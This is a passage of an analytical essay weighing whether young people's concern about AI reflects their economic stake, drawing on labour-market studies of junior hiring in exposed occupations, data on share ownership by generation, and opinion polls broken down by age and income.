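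In Sachs and Kotlikoff's numerical example, the balance between machines and skills lowers the wage. Falling saving does not, although their abstract puts much of the blame on it because, they say, it leaves each generation with less to work with and therefore with lower wages. They also calculate a case in which savers see the breakthrough coming. The wage drops to 2.03 at once, while machines and skills together still total 2.55, and stays there after that total has shrunk to 1.02. Less saving could matter for wages if machines replaced workers less than perfectly.

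Sachs and Kotlikoff cite American incomes as evidence that something like this was already happening. The median man aged 45 to 54 earned 4% more than the median man aged 25 to 34 in 1950, and 41% more in 2011. The pattern among women fits less well, since the gap was slightly smaller in 2011 than in 1970, and they suggest that factory automation hit men harder. *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, which builds on their work, mentions an objection by Mishel and colleagues that the timing is wrong for robots to have caused the changes in American jobs since the 1970s.

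A later model, in *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), softens the conclusion. It finds that better robots are more likely to hurt the young and future generations when people save little, or when consumers readily switch between goods that robots can make and goods that they cannot. In some versions, welfare follows a "noisy U" as robots improve, with small advances lowering it in the long run and large ones raising it. If AI works in the same way, a moderately useful system could be worse for today's young people than a far more capable one. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, is more pessimistic. It finds that machines can reduce the customer base for their own output. Redistribution helps if governments target it by skill and generation, but blunt measures such as mandatory open-source technology can make things worse.

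For generative AI, the most doubtful assumption is that older people's skills become more valuable. A chatbot that drafts contracts may replace the trainee who used to draft them, or it may let the trainee do work that only a partner could do before. Krugman wrote in a later post that he had become less pessimistic about AI shifting income from labour to capital, but more concerned about its effect on the reward for many traditionally valuable skills. Losing that reward would most hurt the people who already have those skills.

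### Two people's stakes

An invented example shows how the labour and financial stakes add up. A 24-year-old expects to earn $1.5 million over the rest of her career and owns $5,000 in shares. A 64-year-old expects to earn another $100,000 before he retires and owns $400,000 in shares. The example assumes that AI raises share prices by 20% and either lowers or raises everyone's wages by 5%, and it ignores taxes and cheaper goods.

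| | 24-year-old | 64-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Change in value of shares | +$1,000 | +$80,000 |
| Change in earnings if wages fall 5% | −$75,000 | −$5,000 |
| **Total if wages fall** | **−$74,000** | **+$75,000** |
| Change in earnings if wages rise 5% | +$75,000 | +$5,000 |
| **Total if wages rise** | **+$76,000** | **+$85,000** |

The older man gains in both cases. Wages would have to fall by 80% to cancel out what he makes on his shares. The young woman's result depends almost entirely on wages, and a fall of less than a tenth of a percent would cancel out her gain from the stock market. AI is therefore dangerous to her because nearly all her wealth consists of future work, not because she owns few assets.

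She may also worry even if she doesn't expect to lose money. If she thinks the two outcomes for wages are equally likely, she expects to gain $1,000 on average. But the difference between her good and bad outcomes is $150,000, compared with $10,000 for him. She could reasonably tell a pollster that she is more concerned than excited.

High share prices can hurt people who have yet to buy. Suppose a worker who owns $5,000 in shares plans to invest another $150,000, a tenth of her earnings, over her career. If prices rise 20% now and stay there, that money will buy a sixth fewer shares. She loses nothing if prices rose because companies will pay out 20% more per share, since fewer shares will bring her the same income. But if prices rose only because investors became more enthusiastic, her $150,000 will buy what $125,000 would have bought before. That $25,000 loss is far larger than the $1,000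 she gained on the shares she already owned.

In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, a unit of savings always buys one machine, however profitable machines have become, so young savers get the whole benefit of higher returns. In a stock market where prices already reflect the expected profits, most of the benefit goes to people who owned shares before prices rose. The model leaves out this rise in prices, and in this respect it overstates how much the young gain.

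A crash would reverse these effects. The 64-year-old would have little time to recover, as Gioino points out, while the 24-year-old could buy shares cheaply for years. The exception is a young employee of an AI company who is paid partly in its shares, because she could lose her job and her savings at the same time.

### Writers who reject the argument

Some critics say the threat to jobs is imaginary, at least so far. In a Labor Day post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argues that people notice how automation replaces workers but overlook two other effects that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo described in 2019. Automation makes production cheaper, which raises demand for work machines cannot do, and it creates new tasks. For example, a programmer who writes less code may spend the time deciding what code AI should write and checking the result.

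Smith relies partly on a 2026 paper by Hartley and colleagues on the fear of losing one's job to AI. They found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI were more afraid of being replaced, and so were workers who used AI for more of the working day. But they found no link between exposure and actual job loss. Smith concludes that people don't know how they produce value at work, and that when they see AI do some of their tasks, they wrongly infer that it could do the whole job.

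If he is right, the economic half of the stake argument is weak, but the psychological half looks stronger, because people whose jobs are more exposed do seem to feel more threatened. The result also provides little evidence about newcomers, since graduates who aren't hired have not lost a job.

Burgess (2026), in *Young people should be optimistic about AI*, makes a similar case directly to young people. He cites an estimate by *The Economist* that AI has created about a million American jobs and destroyed about 200,000. In his view, pessimists assume a fixed amount of work to share between people and machines. He argues that it makes no sense to stop hiring research assistants, because those who once spent a semester entering and cleaning data can now spend most of it analysing the data. He accepts that AI threatens jobs in fields where the amount of work is more or less fixed, such as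 bookkeeping.

A net gain of 800,000 jobs is good news for young people only if they can get those jobs. Some of the new jobs Smith describes are for electricians and AI engineers, and these do not help a 23-year-old who has just trained as a graphic designer. Burgess's research assistant example is a better answer to the stake argument because it is about whether junior work disappears or improves.

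A July 2026 commentary in China Youth Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League, goes further and argues that AI favours the young over established workers. Its title means roughly "AI is on the side of the young once again" (中国青年报's *AI技术又一次站在青年这边* (2026)). Young people, it says, have few old skills that AI could make worthless, can learn new ones cheaply and have decades in which to benefit. The commentary contrasts the steam engine, which a 19th-century weaver could not afford, with language models, which anyone can use for almost nothing. It also compares AI to the electric motor, which was ready in the 1880s but did not raise productivity much until the 1920s, after factories had reorganised around it. If AI follows a similar course, today's young people would be in mid-career when the gains arrive.

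The newspaper has a political reason to be optimistic, since the article is partly a tribute to a speech by Xi Jinping. Still, its economic reasoning is the opposite of Sachs and Kotlikoff's, because it assumes that machines make existing skills obsolete rather than more valuable. The argument is weakest on first jobs. The commentary admits that jobs in customer service, basic copywriting and entry-level coding are already declining, and argues that people will still be needed for their judgement. But people usually acquire judgement by working, and many of them start in those jobs.

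Payal Arora, who has spent two decades doing fieldwork in poorer countries, reverses Collinsworth's claim. In *The privilege of pessimism*, Arora (2025) argues that despair about digital technology is a Western habit and that young people in the Global South are hopeful. In an essay for Imminent, a research centre run by the translation company Translated, she calls them "rational optimists" who see AI as a new tool against corruption, poverty and joblessness. She told the Rockefeller Foundation that these young people have no choice but to be hopeful if they want to control their future.

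Pew's surveys give Arora's argument only limited support, because young adults in several rich countries are about as relaxed about AI as people in India, Indonesia and Kenya. But her argument does show that "stake" is ambiguous. Collinsworth treats a stake as what people already have and could lose, while Arora treats it as how much better their lives could become. A student with a free chatbot but no savings or secure job has almost no stake in the first sense and may have a large one in the second.

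Others object that the argument proves too much. When ragall (2026) posted Collinsworth's essay on the forum Hacker News, one reader replied that by the same reasoning, optimism about the internet in 2005 was also a class privilege. The internet destroyed many jobs in newspapers and shops. Yet as Krugman points out, Americans were very positive about computers in 1999, and in 2015, 71% thought that technology companies had a good effect on the country. Many of those people must have owned no shares, so either they expected to benefit as users or optimism doesn't depend on having a stake.

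### Predictions that could separate the explanations

The main alternatives to the stake argument are a loss of trust in institutions and technology companies, fear of losing the ability to think for oneself, and alarming news. Fortune (2026) emphasizes the wish to think for oneself, while an earlier Fortune (2026) article describes young people's distrust as part of a wider loss of confidence in institutions such as universities. According to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), AI causes far fewer job losses than people think, but frightening headlines and forecasts are affecting the mood.

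Headlines are only partly a rival explanation. If they work by making a young woman fear for her own earnings, then a stake, even a mistaken one, is still what drives her opinion. They are a true rival if they make people gloomy regardless of what they personally stand to lose. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Comparison | If stakes drive attitudes | If something else does |
|---|---|---|
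| Young people in exposed jobs and in other jobs, such as junior programmers and nurses | The programmers are more negative | Little difference |
| Young and old people with similar jobs, savings and prospects | The age gap mostly disappears | The age gap remains |
| Questions about oneself and about society | The age gap is wider on questions about oneself | It is as wide or wider on questions about society |
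| Junior hiring recovers, but the headlines stay alarming | The young become more hopeful | No change if headlines are the cause |
| Share prices fall, but hiring holds up | Older shareholders turn against AI and the young hardly change | No particular difference between the two groups |
| A lottery gives some people shares in AI companies | Winners become more favourable than losers | No difference |

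In Pew's February 2026 survey, the youngest and oldest adults differed more about AI's harm to society than about its harm to them personally, which goes against the stake argument.

Interpreting the lottery's results would require taking the size of the gift into account. A gift of $5,000 in shares that then rise by 20% would bring the 24-year-old $1,000, while a 5% pay cut would cost her $75,000. If she cares about the total, the gift should barely change her opinion. A large change would have to come from something other than the amount, such as feeling that she was now an owner.

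## What AI has done to the jobs and savings of young and old

The stake argument rests on the economic premises that junior workers lose more from AI than senior ones and that young people own few of the assets AI makes more valuable. Payroll records and wealth surveys can test these premises.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). The paper uses monthly records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how far language models could do their tasks and divides them into fifths.

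Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

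For every 100 jobs that people aged 22 to 25 held in November 2022, that age group held about 98 in June 2026, so the 19% figure does not mean that a fifth of young people's jobs have disappeared. Jobs in the two most exposed fifths fell from about 57 to about 51, while the rest grew from about 43 to about 47. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the same period.

Moves between occupations also count twice in this kind of comparison. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but five who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The groups then number 95 and 105, a gap of nearly 10%, although nobody is out of work.

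The gap comes from hiring, which firms have cut more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed since 2022. Over the same period, young workers' chance of leaving or losing a job has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Pay has changed little by comparison, and starting salaries for young people show no clear link with exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

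Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at whether people in each occupation use Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do tasks for them or to help them do the tasks themselves. In occupations where having Claude do the task was more common by one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations), employment growth was about 10 points lower at ages 22 to 25, 4 points lower at 26 to 30 and not clearly different among older workers. In occupations where using Claude for help was more common, employment grew slightly faster among workers over 40. An ordinary downturn would not obviously produce this pattern. The pattern also fits the assumption in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model that machines replace the young and make older workers' skills more valuable.

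### What happened to the 13% figure

Many articles still cite a fall of 13%, which comes from the original version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025. That estimate used a stricter method, which compares occupations within the same firm to remove any shock that hits all of the firm's jobs equally. If a firm loses customers and cuts its young programmers and its young warehouse staff by 10% each, the estimated effect of exposure is zero. If it cuts the programmers by 20% and the warehouse staff by 10%, only the difference counts as an effect of exposure.

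A later version gave 16%, and the 2026 version gives 19%, but these three numbers cannot be compared directly because the first two are within-firm estimates and the third is the simple comparison described above. By the simple comparison, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

The within-firm result has become weaker. With the original rules for choosing firms, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is now about 5%, small enough to be due to chance. The same appendix puts the 2025 estimate at about 11%, slightly below the headline figure at the time. For the second most exposed fifth, the estimate has risen from 10% to about 12%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the weaker result to better matching of job titles to occupations and to filling in missing ones. Within firms, the most exposed jobs did not suffer most, as they should have if AI were the whole explanation.

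The ADP sample also differs from the country as a whole. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew only about 2 points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points less in the ADP data. The true difference in the survey could be zero. In professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing faster than others. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the gap.

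### Junior jobs at firms that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, by the Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), compares firms instead of occupations, using data from LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. The first version covered nearly 62 million workers, and the May 2026 version covers 65 million at more than 280,000 American firms.

A firm counted as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They were under 4% of the firms studied, but they are large and provide about 16% of the jobs. Junior employment at future adopters and at other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment continued to grow as before.

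Some firms in this comparison had not yet advertised an AI job when their junior employment began to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also tracked employment relative to the date of each firm's first such advertisement. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before that date, started to fall about six months after it, and was 8% lower after two years. Most of the decline came from slower hiring, as in the payroll data. Employment fell more among graduates of middle-ranking universities than among those from the most or least prestigious ones.

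Even if AI caused all of this, the effect on the whole job market would have been modest by early 2025. If adopters provide 16% of junior jobs and cut them by 9%, the total number of junior jobs falls by about 1.4%. Firms that posted no such advertisement but whose staff use chatbots would add to this fall, and firms that hire the juniors whom adopters turn away would reduce it. "Junior" refers to rank, so it includes some older career changers.

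The fall began soon after ChatGPT appeared, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped filling jobs they expected AI to do later. If those managers were too optimistic about AI, the jobs may come back.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked for changes across the whole American economy and described their 2025 results in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not grow either. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet spread, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. An update on 14 October 2026 again found no link between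 AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Yale researchers compare their method to an alarm that would notice a burning house but might miss "a small fire starting on the stove". In the ADP payroll sample, workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the total, about 57% of them were in the more exposed jobs, and their employment in those jobs fell by 11%. That is a loss of about 0.6% of all employment, which Yale's method might miss. Yale's result is therefore good evidence against mass unemployment from AI but weak evidence about graduates.

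The Danish evidence is harder to reconcile with the American payroll study. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official monthly records of their pay and hours up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet earnings and hours did not differ measurably between workers who had adopted chatbots and those who had not. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects of more than 2% after two years, and the result also held for early-career jobs.

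The American gap was already about 13 points in 2024, so the difference between the countries is not explained by the Danish records ending before AI agents became common at work. Danish firms may have reacted differently, or something other than AI may have caused much of the American gap. Employers who expect AI to replace junior workers may also cut hiring whether or not they have adopted it, in which case comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss the effect.

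### Interest rates, over-hiring, remote work and schooling

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reports that Iscenko and Millet (2026) found a larger decline in job advertisements in occupations more exposed to AI, but that the decline started in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They argue that rising interest rates fit this timing better than AI does. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

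In their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that interest rates affect total employment, but not that they explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap in hiring kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. However, the reply's measure of sensitivity to rates is from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the rise in rates hurt office jobs.

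The 2026 version of the payroll study tests several such explanations. The table compares employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026. It uses firms with records going back to 2018. The margins of error are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap in growth (points) | Margin of error |
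|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | ±8 |
| How much of the work people can do from home | −15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | ±10 |
| All three | −8 | ±11 |

Over-hiring by technology companies in 2021 and 2022 explains little of the gap, which is almost the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. During the pandemic, office workers kept their jobs while others lost theirs, so exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, 13 of which may only be a return to normal. But most of that return had happened by November 2022, and the gap is now about 17 points wider than in 2018 and 2019.

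Remote work could make employers less willing to hire juniors, because new staff learn less when nobody sits beside them. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll data and found that the link remained. The two teams define juniors differently, one by job title and the other by age, so the disagreement is unresolved.

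Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap and leaves it within the margin of error. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be replacing the textbook knowledge that degrees provide, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Even among occupations with few graduates, however, the most exposed have shrunk while the least exposed have grown.

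A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt the young most. When a firm stops recruiting and nobody leaves, its 40-year-old employees may be unaffected, but that year's graduates can't get jobs there. The economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens call this a "low-hire, low-fire" economy. They found that the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than two points between April 2023 and December 2025, with no comparable fall among people aged 25 to 64, CIO Dive reports. They attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among the young to growing demand for the skills that AI jobs require, according to Higher Ed Dive. This differs from AI replacing young workers, because it means employers want recruits who already know more.

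### Evidence from the second half of 2026

According to most research since the summer, finding work has become harder in exposed occupations. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in November, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. Unemployed people in these occupations were taking longer to find a job, but workers were not losing their jobs faster.

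The Dallas Fed had earlier found the same result but a different cause. In its analysis, young people's employment in exposed jobs fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into work from outside the labour force, as students do when they start a job after their final exams. Official statistics may never count such people as unemployed, so a shortage of first jobs can reduce employment without raising unemployment much.

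An October study from France, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern. It reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Contract terminations also fell, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. The French decline in hiring makes a purely American cause, such as Federal Reserve policy, less convincing as a full explanation, although European interest rates also rose in 2022.

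Established workers are affected too. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) found that unemployed people's chances of finding work had fallen most for those with stable work histories, and more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. A 45-year-old accountant who loses her job may therefore also struggle to find another. But as long as employers avoid layoffs, people who already have jobs are protected in a way that new graduates are not.

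*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against a large effect on graduates. It uses the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group always rises in June, July and August, by nearly two percentage points, so the study compares the summer of 2026 with the four summers before it. The rate did not jump, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added almost two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

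That survey includes few recent graduates in any month, so a moderate effect could go undetected. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work. Their result and the payroll result can both be true if graduates who cannot find work as programmers or analysts take other jobs. Those graduates would be employed but still have reason to feel that AI had left them worse off.

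American employers have probably cut the hiring of young people in exposed occupations more than other hiring, since payrolls, online profiles and unemployment records all show it. AI is probably one of the causes, because the link with automation in particular, the sharp difference by age and the similar pattern in France are hard to explain without it. How much AI contributed is much less certain, because adjusting for schooling reduces the gap between the most and least exposed jobs from 18 points to 9, which is within the margin of error. The evidence is against a general loss of jobs, and there is little sign that AI has lowered young workers' pay.

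This evidence supports the stake argument's premise about junior workers only in a limited form, that there are fewer openings in certain careers. It does not show whether AI is moving income from labour to capital. Young people's difficulty is real, whatever the cause. The Roosevelt Institute points out that higher education no longer protects young workers from unemployment as well as it used to.

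### Who owns the shares

Share ownership can be measured by the proportion of people in an age group who own any shares, including those in a retirement account, or by the proportion of total share value that the group owns. These measures are easy to confuse, but the young do much better on the first than on the second.

The value of what people own differs greatly between generations. Gioino reports that baby boomers hold 54% of American shares, worth more than $25 trillion, although they are about a fifth of the population. Their assets of all kinds total more than $85 trillion, while Gen Z, which is about as large, has about $6 trillion in wealth. Much of this difference would exist in any period, because people save over a working life and the youngest members of Gen Z are still at school.

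In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, about half of households headed by someone under 35 had a retirement account, as did about half of those headed by someone aged 65 to 74. But among households with an account, the typical balance was about $19,000 in the younger group and $200,000 in the older one. The survey took place before most of the AI boom in shares, so it indicates who was in a position to gain from it.

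Many of these accounts are now heavily invested in technology. According to Gioino, the ten largest mutual funds in 401(k) plans, the main kind of workplace retirement account in the United States, hold an average of 38% of their assets in technology and communication companies. If those shares rose by 30% and everything else stayed flat, such a fund would gain about 11%, or about $2,200 for the typical young account holder and $23,000 for the typical older one. A young investor who thinks in percentages would have as much reason to be pleased as an older one.

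Averages also don't show how unequal wealth is within each age group. If boomers' shares were divided equally, each boomer would have about $370,000 worth. But about half of households aged 65 to 74 had no retirement account in 2022. Some of these owned shares in other ways, but many had little or no financial stake in AI. The average net worth of all households aged 65 to 74 was about $1.8 million, more than four times the median of about $410,000, because a small number of very rich households raised the average. Among households under 35, the average was also more than four times the median ($184,000 against $39,000).

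Traditional pensions further reduce older people's financial stake. A retired teacher's pension fund may hold many technology shares, but if her plan promises a fixed amount, she gains nothing when those shares rise. The employer or the taxpayer gains instead, because they can pay less into the fund.

Some young people start investing earlier than their parents did. Phone apps let them buy fractions of a share for a few dollars, and many employers enrol new staff in a retirement plan unless they opt out. These investments give them a financial stake in AI, but a small one compared with their future earnings.

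The young own little by dollar value, but the age gap is much smaller in who owns any shares at all. If attitudes toward AI depend on the size of the gain, older people with large portfolios should be the most hopeful, and the many older people without shares should be no more hopeful than the young. If attitudes depend only on whether someone owns shares, the two age groups should hardly differ.

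### Beliefs and records

In the Axios poll from August 2026, 27% of people aged 18 to 34 said that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, though only 3% had lost one themselves. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross. About 3% of those workers also said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion.

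The 27% could be high because many people know of the same cases, but the 3% is hard to reconcile with the records. Three percent of roughly 160 million American workers would be nearly 5 million people, about 25 times *The Economist*'s estimate of 200,000 jobs destroyed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that separations had fallen, which makes millions of extra dismissals unlikely.

Surveys tend to exaggerate rare events, because a few mistaken answers make a large difference. If only 2% of the workers who had kept their jobs answered yes by mistake, they would make up about two thirds of Dixon's yes answers. Some employers add to the confusion by presenting ordinary cuts as a move to AI, but not all do. Amazon said it was reducing bureaucracy when it announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, as it expanded its work on AI (Fortune, 2026).

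These polls also focus on lost jobs, but the records show few dismissals due to AI and a drop in openings for newcomers. A graduate may not know that an opening would have existed without AI. Young people may therefore overestimate how many workers AI has displaced and still be right that it has made starting a career harder for them.

Older workers' beliefs match the records less well. In Gallup's survey, people aged 45 to 59 were the most likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, yet in the payroll data, experienced workers in exposed occupations have done about as well as others their age. People in this age group may be thinking of the future, their children, or how hard it would be to find another job if they lost theirs.

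The timing also fits poorly with the idea that young people turned against AI because of the jobs they had lost. About two thirds of the gap between the most and least exposed occupations had opened by 2024. In Pew's survey that year, under-30s were still 17 points less likely than people aged 50 to 64 to be mainly concerned about AI, a slightly larger difference than in 2022. They overtook that group only in the next two years. Either news of a hiring slowdown took time to spread, since people first have to finish their studies, apply for jobs and hear how their friends got on, or something besides the job market changed their minds.

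## Attitudes by income, wealth and position in the industry

If people judge AI by what they stand to gain, those with more money should view it more favorably at any age. American polls broadly confirm this for income. Wealth is a closer measure of economic stake, but there is much less evidence on it.

### Household income

In April 2025 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In households with incomes above $200,000, 60% expected more good, compared with 26% in households below $50,000. The poll repeated the question in March 2026. The last two columns show the shares who were very or somewhat excited or concerned about AI.

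| Household income | More good, 2025 | More good, 2026 | More harm, 2025 | More harm, 2026 | Excited, 2026 | Concerned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 26% | 26% | 59% | 60% | 29% | 79% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 36% | 38% | 46% | 55% | 35% | 84% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 49% | 37% | 37% | 55% | 36% | 83% |
| Over $200,000 | 60% | 52% | 30% | 41% | 52% | 76% |

Quinnipiac does not publish the size of each income group, but the richest is certainly small. If it made up a tenth of the 2026 sample, its margin of error would be about 10 points, and its fall from 60% to 52% could be due to chance. The 26-point gap between the richest and poorest groups is too large to be due to chance. Still, much of the pattern depends on the richest group, since excitement in the other groups ranges only from 29% to 36%.

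Concern about AI differs much less between rich and poor people than hope does. Rich people are more likely to see something good in AI, but more than three quarters of them are also worried about it.

The 2026 poll also allows a comparison between income and age:

| Answer, March 2026 | Under $50,000 | Over $200,000 | Gen Z | Baby boomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat excited | 29% | 52% | 35% | 34% |
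| More good than harm in daily life | 26% | 52% | 36% | 33% |
| More good than harm in health care | 34% | 66% | 44% | 48% |
| More good than harm in education | 26% | 34% | 29% | 30% |
| Fewer job opportunities | 72% | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| People leading AI do not represent their interests | 45% | 48% | 52% | 43% |

What people hope to get from AI in daily life and health care varies widely with income but hardly at all with age. On job opportunities, the gap between Gen Z and boomers is larger than the gap between rich and poor, so low income does not seem to explain young people's pessimism about jobs. Few people at any income feel that those leading AI development represent their interests, with 8% saying so in the richest households and 5% in the poorest.

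Income differences between the generations could produce only a small age gap. If a tenth of Gen Z moved from the $100,000–200,000 income group to the group below $50,000 and adopted its views, the share of Gen Z expecting more good than harm would fall by only about one percentage point.

Low income also does not explain why young people became more negative about AI. Between the two polls, the share expecting more good than harm fell from 47% to 36% in Gen Z but stayed at 26% in the poorest households. The share expecting more harm rose most, by 18 points, in households earning $100,000–200,000. This is not conclusive, because optimism in the poorest households was already low and had less room to fall. But if having little money turned people against AI, the pattern should be closer to the opposite.

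Household income is also a rough measure of a person's stake. A retired couple living on $45,000 a year may own their home and a million dollars in shares, yet by income they count among the poorest. A 22-year-old living with well-paid parents counts among the richest, though none of the money is hers. These errors probably make the link between money and optimism look weaker than it is, and they affect the youngest and oldest respondents most.

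One poll covered only low-paid workers, which removes some of the income gap between young and old. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports on the poll, which was run by the pollster HarrisX and Merit America, a non-profit that trains workers for better-paid jobs. Among the respondents, who all earned under $50,000, those under 45 were more likely than older ones to view AI positively. The poll is from January 2026, before some of the sharpest rises in pessimism among the young.

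### Whether the money itself matters

Richer people are also better educated and use AI more, so their optimism may come from something other than money. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, tried to separate these influences by surveying 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and using regression, which estimates how each trait relates to an attitude when the others are held constant. Income did not predict support for developing AI, or whether people thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Concern about specific harms was 0.04 points higher on a seven-point scale for each step up in income. People with more education and people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT were more supportive.

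These results weaken the stake argument less than they appear to. Palm and colleagues also controlled for how far people agreed that Silicon Valley's innovators should have the freedom to innovate. If money makes people friendlier to Silicon Valley, and therefore to AI, this control hides part of its effect. The model as reported also omits age, and the respondents came from an opt-in panel.

The 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll gives a rough idea of how much the difference in attitudes between rich and poor households might depend on how often they use AI. Of people who used AI tools very often, 74% expected AI to do more good than harm in daily life, compared with 50% of those who used them sometimes, 28% of those who used them rarely and 20% of those who never did. In the richest households, 35% used AI very often and 14% never did, compared with 10% and 42% in the poorest. If the two groups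 differed only in how often they used AI, 50% of the richest and 34% of the poorest would have expected more good than harm, a gap of 16 points, or about half the actual gap of 34 points.

The rest of the gap could come from money, education, occupation or other factors. Even the part associated with using AI may be partly economic, since a lawyer whose chatbot saves her an hour a day gets a benefit at work that a cleaner does not.

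### One's own job and everyone else's

In June 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed a probability-based sample of 1,533 Americans who had a job or wanted one, for Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal advocacy group. In the *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), 34% of those with a job expected AI to improve it, 24% expected AI to make it harder or less satisfying, 6% expected AI to replace them, and 34% expected no effect.

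High earners were more hopeful. Semafor reports that 40% of workers earning $100,000 or more expected their own jobs to improve, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports a similar gap by education, with 46% of college graduates and 19% of workers with a high-school education expecting improvement. Among low-paid workers, 10% expected AI to replace them, twice the share among the high-paid, and a little over a fifth expected it to make their jobs worse in some other way. Nearly half expected no effect or did not answer. Low-paid workers seem less hopeful mainly because many think AI has little to do with their work, and about half never use it there.

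Workers answered differently when the question was about the American economy. Sixty-seven percent thought AI would make working life worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure, and 30% thought AI would improve it. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) reports that this view was consistent across race, gender, education and income.

The wording explains part of the contrast, because only the question about one's own job let people choose "no effect". But even among workers who expected some effect on their own job, 53% expected an improvement, compared with 31% of those who gave an answer about the economy.

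These results support the claim that economic stake shapes people's judgements about AI's effects on themselves, but count against it for their judgements about the country. High earners expect to gain more from AI than low earners do, but they are no more optimistic about its effect on work in general. Studies of voting found a similarly weak link between people's own finances and their judgements about the national economy.

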